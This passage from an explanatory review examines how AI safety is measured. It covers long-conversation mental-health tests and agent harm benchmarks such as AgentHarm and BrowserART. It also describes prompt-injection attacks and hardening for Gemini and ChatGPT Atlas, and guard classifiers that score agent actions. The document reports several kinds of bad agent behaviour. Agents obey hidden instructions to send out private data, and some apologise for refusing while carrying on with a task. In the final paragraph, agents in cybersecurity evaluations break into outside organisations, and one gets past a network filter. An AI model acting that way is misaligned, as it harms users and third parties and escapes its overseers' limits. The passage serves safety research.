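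These measurements were unsettled. The August model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and 68.8% in the November addendum about two weeks later. OpenAI had warned that the tests might evolve.

The November results, which are comparable with one another, suggest that retraining helped more than sending conversations to a reasoning model could have. On mental health, the August default model scored 25.1%, the GPT-5 reasoning model 46.6% and the retrained October model 94.4%. GPT-5.1 Instant, the next default model, scored lower than the October model, at 88.3%. Early measurements from real use, however, suggested a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence.

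### Simulated users in 2026

A fixed conversation can't show what would have happened if the model had answered differently earlier. By May 2026, OpenAI was also testing with simulated users who respond to the model and try to draw out bad replies. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of all replies in these conversations that complied with OpenAI's policies, whereas the company's standard tests check only the final reply.

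| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

Self-harm, the category that developers have worked on longest, now has the lowest score. Nearly 9% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies in the self-harm conversations broke the policy. Because the score counts replies, the share of conversations with at least one bad reply could be much higher. OpenAI considers the model largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users.

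OpenAI reported further progress later that month in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% where the user might harm others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the first figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most two-thirds before, so the earlier model fell short in at least a third of those cases.

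### Tests by outside researchers

OpenAI designed all of these tests itself. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the real chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. OpenAI and Google helped fund the research. The researchers selected 589 conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages each, most of them with GPT-4o. They replayed each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, then had a newer model write the next reply. A judge model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

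When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages from the same history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The judge matched human labels only 77.9% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The extra messages also contain bad replies from the original chatbot, which a new model might imitate. After Moore and colleagues statistically controlled for those replies, 100 extra messages still increased delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic affinity, by about 6. Attempts to discourage harm fell by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on whether models directly helped with harm, which early red-teaming mostly looked for.

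Moore and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer the same messages again. It showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of cases, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Part of the drop was to be expected because the researchers had selected harmful conversations. The original ChatGPT conversations may also have involved system instructions and memory that the replay lacked. If so, tests of the bare model would understate the risk. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the app and the bare model directly, because researchers almost never test the apps people use.

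Real conversation histories differ from person to person, which makes it hard to see how a model's behaviour changes over time. Sterna and colleagues instead wrote one script in which a stressed, isolated and sleep-deprived man gradually develops psychosis over 30 daily messages. They sent it to 15 models, and four trained psychology students rated every reply. The table shows six of the models.

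| Model | First treats the messages as a clinical concern | First advises the user to step back from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |

GPT-5.1 Instant detected the problem fairly early but kept presenting itself as the user's helper. It had scored 94.5% on OpenAI's emotional reliance test, so a model can follow a developer's policy in most replies and still never suggest a break during a month of worsening messages. By contrast, Sterna and colleagues criticise Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as a patient too soon, a mistake that a scorer would encourage if it rewarded every mention of a therapist.

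Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might change the order. The script continues the same way whatever the model says, as do the histories in *DelusionEval*, so both tests show how models respond to someone who is getting worse, but not whether better replies would have helped.

Some models can detect distress without acting on it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations with and without delusions. Two smaller open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, tried to intervene far less often in the delusional versions, although they recognised the distress when explicitly asked about it. A developer might therefore be able to use such a model to score conversations that it handles badly as a chatbot.

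Researchers have lengthened their tests as the problem has become better known. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early benchmark on delusions, used conversations of 12 turns. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores.

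### Long documents and many examples

A single long message can also change a model's behaviour, such as one containing a pasted report or a list of examples for the model to follow. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic reported in 2024, relies on such a list. Meta trained Llama 3 to resist it, but a model with that training could still encourage a lonely user's delusion, because nothing in the conversation would resemble the attack.

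*LongSafety* (2025) tests ordinary tasks with long inputs. Its 1,543 cases average 5,424 words and cover seven safety issues and six types of task. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe answers less than 55% of the time. The automated judge was 92% accurate. If that accuracy held across the benchmark, a model's true rate of safe answers would be within eight percentage points of its score.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The overall rate also can't show how much length mattered, since some of the tasks could be difficult even with short inputs.

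### What length does to a safety scorer

A scorer has a limited input length, so software may cut a long conversation to fit. If the software keeps the end, it may drop the message in which the user first mentioned suicide, and a later question about medicines will look ordinary. Keeping the beginning instead would cut off the reply that needs scoring. Safe RLHF's cost model was trained on inputs of up to 512 tokens, enough for five messages of 100 tokens each.

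A larger limit doesn't help much if the training examples are short. The guards in *LongGuard* received the full text and still caught far fewer unsafe passages as the harmless filler grew. A developer can easily add filler to existing examples, but this only teaches a scorer to find one bad passage in a long text, and the library example has no single bad passage.

Developers need labelled conversations to train a scorer, and these are slow to produce. Moore and colleagues limited their main test to 20 messages partly because people had to read every excerpt to check it and remove personal details. They couldn't do this reliably for the longer histories, so they didn't release them. A scorer trained on the released excerpts will therefore lack the earlier messages that made models behave worse.

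The scorer may also need information from a different conversation. Someone might describe a plan to hurt another person in one chat and ask a seemingly harmless question in the next. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" for such cases in 2026. A specially trained model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time when a serious safety concern arises. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because an error in a note could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless question as dangerous or to miss a real warning.

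OpenAI also tests ChatGPT's models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports significant gains on these tests. OpenAI also runs the tests with safety notes from other conversations. When OpenAI introduced these notes in May, they covered only self-harm and harm to others, so they weren't designed to track a growing delusion or an increasing dependence on ChatGPT.

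## Tool use: harmful requests that become actions

OpenAI's safety notes give ChatGPT information about what a user wrote in earlier conversations. Developers call a model an agent when it works through a task using tools that let it browse, run code or send messages. A safety scorer also needs information about what an agent did, because an agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence. In that case, a cost model that receives only a prompt and a text answer has no harmful text to score.

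### Three ways to tidy a shared drive

Suppose the library gives its model access to a shared drive, and a librarian asks it to free up some space.

| What the model does | What it tells the librarian | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes the largest folder. | The drive has 40 GB more space. | The folder held the only copy of the reading group's notes. |
| It moves old files to an archive, then makes the archive public so that everyone can find them. | The old files are now in the archive. | Some of the files list members' home addresses. |
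| It opens a file in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to email out the membership list, and sends the list. | The drive has 40 GB more space. | The model obeyed someone other than the librarian. |

The request and the reply are harmless in every row, so a scorer given only those two texts would probably rate all three cases as safe. The deletion is harmful because of its effect; the same command would have been fine for a folder of duplicates. Moving files and changing who can open an archive are both routine, but together they expose the addresses. In the last row, the harmful instruction is in a file that the scorer isn't given.

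A log of the model's actions would help only if the scorer had learned to recognize harmful ones. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a checker for tool calls, argues that Llama Guard classifies a command to erase a disk based on the surrounding text, not on whether the erasure can be undone.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, that even a perfectly safe model could follow hidden instructions because they look legitimate to it. People often ask for emails to be sent, and a request to email someone a list doesn't resemble the abuse or dangerous advice in red-team data.

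### AgentHarm's tasks and scores

A user may also ask an agent for something plainly harmful, which the model has the same reason to refuse as in chat. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested how often 15 models refused such requests. Most of the researchers worked at Gray Swan AI or the UK AI Security Institute.

AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Most of these topics also appear among Safe RLHF's 14 categories, so AgentHarm mainly tests known harms, now carried out with tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport. Every task has a harmless counterpart, in this case reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows whether the agent can do that kind of work. Versions with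 fewer details, or with a hint about which tool to use first, bring the total to 440.

Each task needs two to eight tools. The researchers built 104 imitation tools that return prepared responses, so an email the agent sends is never delivered.

AgentHarm measures refusals and completed steps separately. A language model reads the agent's messages and decides whether it refused. The harm score comes from a checklist that people wrote for each task. The passport checklist covers whether the agent used the search, web page and email tools, whether it used them in the right order, whether it wrote to the right address, and whether the email asked for the passport. If the four checks count equally, an agent that got only the address wrong would score 75%. On the checklist, a language model judges only narrow points, such as what the email asked for, which limits how much its mistakes can affect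 the score.

The researchers tested each model with the plain requests and again with a jailbreak text written for chatbots, which they had adapted slightly for agents. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Refused, plain request | Harm score, plain request | Refused, jailbreak | Harm score, jailbreak | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
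| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 11.1% | 90.5% | 6.6% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 38.6% |

Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o refused only about half of the harmful requests, and Mistral Large 2 refused almost none. The jailbreak worked on most models and didn't make them less capable. On the tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, almost exactly its score on the harmless versions.

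A low harm score can result from poor skills or good safety training. A smaller, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model refused 70% of the plain requests and had a harm score of 14.0%, but it scored only 44.3% on harmless tasks. An agent that refused as often but did the remaining tasks as well as GPT-4o would have a harm score of about 27%. If a developer improves an agent's use of tools without changing how often it refuses, the agent's harm score will rise.

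Refusal rates can also mislead, because they can stay almost the same while harm scores rise. Some companies let customers force a model to call a tool. When Claude 3 Opus was forced to do this, it refused 84.5% of the tasks, compared with 85.2% before, but its harm score rose from 14.4% to 29.5%. The tasks it didn't refuse can account for only about 13 points of the new score (15.5% of the tasks, at an average of 84.0%). The other 16 or so came from runs that the judge counted as refusals, in which the agent had already completed part of the checklist. Some of those steps may have been harmless, such as a web search.

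The timing of a refusal matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. If an agent stops before emailing an order to a forger, the forger never receives it, but apologizing after the email is sent doesn't undo the order. A chatbot that stops halfway through an answer may already have given away the dangerous part.

GPT-4o seems to have been able to identify more of the harmful tasks than it refused. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity, its harm score fell from 48.4% to 16.6% on plain requests, and from 72.7% to 9.5% with the jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 improved somewhat on plain requests but hardly at all with the jailbreak. A developer using such an instruction would also have to check how many harmless tasks it made the agent refuse.

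AgentHarm's prompts are all in English, and the user sends only one message, so the benchmark doesn't test some of the interactions that caused trouble in chat. An agent could pass and still fail when someone builds up to the harmful task over several turns.

### The same models in chat and as agents

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether models were less careful as agents by rewriting some of the tasks as questions that a model could answer in one reply without tools. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

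| Model | As an agent | In chat | As an agent, jailbreak | In chat, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

All four models refused plain requests more often in chat than as agents. But the percentages in the table are all consistent with a sample of 44 tasks. If that was the sample size, the gap was only three tasks for each Claude model and ten for GPT-4o. With the jailbreak, the gap was the same size for GPT-4o and much wider for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent.

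In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference for some models. Their test, BrowserART, released in 2024, has 100 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a web browser, each paired with a chat request for the same harm. For example, the chat request might ask for a scam email, and the browser task would have the agent write the email in a webmail page and send it.

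In 47 of the tasks, the harm is in what the agent writes, and in the other 53 it is in what the agent does, often through steps that are each harmless alone. One click on an advertisement is normal, but hundreds of fake clicks defraud the advertiser. For ten of these tasks, the researchers' imitation websites count the agent's actions, and the test records harm once the count passes a limit, so it detects harmful sequences that no single message would reveal.

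Models that refused most of the chat requests often attempted the browser tasks. The difference was largest for GPT-4o, which attempted 12% of the harms in chat and 74% as a browser agent, and smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o also judged the responses. Kumar and colleagues checked its verdicts and found mistakes in both directions, but not enough to change the overall result.

Kumar and colleagues also looked for the cause. Giving the chat models dummy tools made little difference. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat request didn't make most models less safe either, although it did affect Gemini 1.5. They therefore suspect that the models had no safety training for work as agents, where long inputs and tool calls come together. Another possible cause is the software that runs the agent, which adds its own instructions about choosing the next action. In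 AgentHarm, one added instruction made GPT-4o refuse much more often, so instructions that push a model to get on with the task could plausibly make it refuse less.

Some of the browser agents apologised, said they couldn't help, and then carried on with the task. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned during training that refusal wording earns a good safety score, whether or not they stop. Safe RLHF's Beaver-v1 similarly declined a question about weapons and then discussed them. A text scorer might mark the apology as safe in both cases, but with the agent it would also miss the harm that followed, because the agent causes it by clicking rather than by writing text.

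*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites another comparison, in which a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks that its underlying model refused every time in chat. All three comparisons found that models refused less often as agents than in chat, but they used different tasks and software, and the gap ranged from a few tasks to most of the test. The models tested date from around 2024. Developers have since trained newer models specifically to work with tools, so the old rates are a poor guide to how often current agents refuse.

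### Repeated training against hidden instructions

Training an agent to refuse harmful requests from its user doesn't protect it from malicious instructions written by other people. Google's Gemini, for example, can read a user's email and calendar, and anyone can add text to them by sending a message or an invitation.

Shi and colleagues tested this with simulated conversations that contained invented private details, such as a passport number. In each one, Gemini looks up data for the user, and the data include a hidden instruction to send the private details to the attacker through a function call, such as one that sends an email. An automated attacker writes the instruction and improves it by trial and error. The attacker doesn't know the private details or what the user asked, so the same instruction has to work in many conversations. An attack succeeds only if Gemini makes the intended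 function call with the correct private details in it.

The researchers used the same system to produce training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. They generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information.
2. They inserted hidden instructions that had succeeded against the model.
3. They generated replies that ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked.

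To get the good replies, they added a warning to the prompt and threw away any reply that still obeyed the attacker. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and trained it with reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the training generalized.

The table gives attack success rates when the attacker could adapt to each model. The TAP and Actor-Critic attacks use ordinary sentences, while Beam Search builds strings of random-looking tokens.

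| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, which Shi and colleagues summarise as a reduction of about 47%, meaning percentage points. Some of the improvement carried over to the calendar, but TAP still succeeded there nearly every time.

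The attacks written in ordinary sentences held up best. Shi and colleagues think this is partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and they have found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. The two Gemini models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training.

Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing hidden instructions that the attacker had developed against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and only 18% on Gemini 2.5. If the researchers had stopped there, Gemini 2.5 would have looked much safer, and they say they would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Meta's retests of old attacks on new versions of Llama 2 have the same weakness, because they provide little evidence about attacks written for the new version.

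In the hardest case, adding a simple defence outside the model helped more than the training did. The researchers placed a warning after the retrieved data, telling the model not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate in the calendar test was then 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. But a user may want an agent to share private information, for instance to give an airline a passport number. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning may work less well against attacks with several steps than in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra function call. The test used the same attack methods that had produced the training data, so Gemini's resistance to other methods is unknown.

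OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a search for longer attacks on the company's Atlas browser agent, which can click and type in a user's accounts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write instructions that can be hidden in web pages, emails and other material the agent might read. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model uses this record to improve the next draft. Outside attackers don't have access to the agent's reasoning.

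Some of the resulting attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. A resignation letter can be polite, and none of Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories would cover it.

OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed and repeats the search against the updated agent, as in a red-teaming round that tests actions instead of answers. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. The attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human red team and outside reports had missed. In December 2025, the company said it had given all Atlas users a newly trained version of the agent.

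OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became or compare it with Gemini. The company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. It advises users to stay logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, read confirmation requests carefully, and give narrow instructions. The librarian's request to free up some space is the kind of instruction it warns about, because a vague task makes it easier for hidden text to steer the agent.

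### Scoring actions as well as text

Training methods like Google's need a way to recognise a bad action. When an attack has a known goal, a program can easily check whether the agent made the forbidden call. But nobody can write such a check in advance for every folder an agent might wrongly delete, so developers have started to train guard classifiers on labelled records of agents at work.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes one such guard. Llama Guard and similar classifiers mainly judge the last message in a conversation, but AgentDoG judges the whole sequence of actions and tool responses. It labels the sequence unsafe if the agent behaved unsafely at any step, even if the final reply is fine.

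The researchers also label where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. For the emailed membership list, those labels would be a hidden instruction, unauthorised disclosure and loss of privacy. For the deleted folder, the source would be the agent's own reasoning, and the failure would be acting without confirmation. A developer couldn't tell from a single cost score that the two cases need different fixes. The scheme also covers agents that finish a task correctly but waste money or computing time, which no list of harmful chat topics would include.

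Labelling whole sequences doesn't settle when the guard should step in. A guard that waits until the task ends can detect that the public archive contains home addresses, but by then strangers may have read them. Checking each action separately beforehand can block a deletion, but might approve both the move to the archive and the change that makes the archive public. To catch the combination in time, the guard has to check each new action together with the earlier ones. The records can get very long, and *TRACE* (2026) proposes compressing them while keeping the signs of risk, which it notes are often spread across the user's instructions, the tools' output, and the agent's plans and actions.

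Some guards do much worse on records of tool use than on chat. The small guard in *UniGuard* did, and Llama Guard 3 raised far more false alarms in tool use than in English chat.

Newer and larger models do better but still make many mistakes. *OSGuard* (2026) tests whether guards can tell if a computer-use agent's action is allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general model instructed to act as a guard, was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeAction, a guard designed for computer-use agents and running on the same Claude model, was right 58% of the time.

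If its mistakes were independent, a guard with 79.9% accuracy per action would judge all ten actions in a short task correctly only about 11% of the time. Real tasks may be easier, since Gemini made no mistakes on the actions from a standard set of computer tasks, and OSGuard includes actions from agents that propose openly unsafe steps. DeAction, which was released with a different benchmark, did better than the Claude model with plain instructions on the standard tasks, but it was right about only 35.2% of the actions from the unsafe agents, compared with 57.1% for Claude. A developer who relied on results from ordinary tasks would have chosen the guard that was worse at recognising danger. OSGuard has no matching chat test, so its figures can't show how much accuracy a guard loses by moving from text to actions.

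The results also depend on how borderline actions are counted. *ToolSafe* (2026) tests guards on individual tool calls, including some from AgentHarm tasks. Its own guard did best overall when guards had to distinguish three levels of safety, but came second on part of the test when borderline calls counted as safe. An operator who can't undo an agent's actions would probably want to treat borderline calls as unsafe and accept more interruptions.

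*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) calculates a safety score from a model's internal states instead of having the model write out a verdict. The method is meant to work for both harmful text and unsafe tool use.

*RAIL Guard* (2026) tested what a text scorer misses by running the same agent tasks in four versions. One had no guard, one judged only text before allowing a tool to run, one judged the tool call itself, and one judged the tool call and also corrected the agent's plan. Each version had 1,600 runs, split among four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the tasks were the same, any difference between the text guard and the tool-call guard comes from what they judge, which the comparisons between chat and agent benchmarks can't establish.

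In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a July report by Anadolu Agency. The evaluations involved hacking exercises, but no user had asked for attacks on those organisations. In September, Press Trust of India reported a later case in which an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. That case seems to have involved no harmful request.
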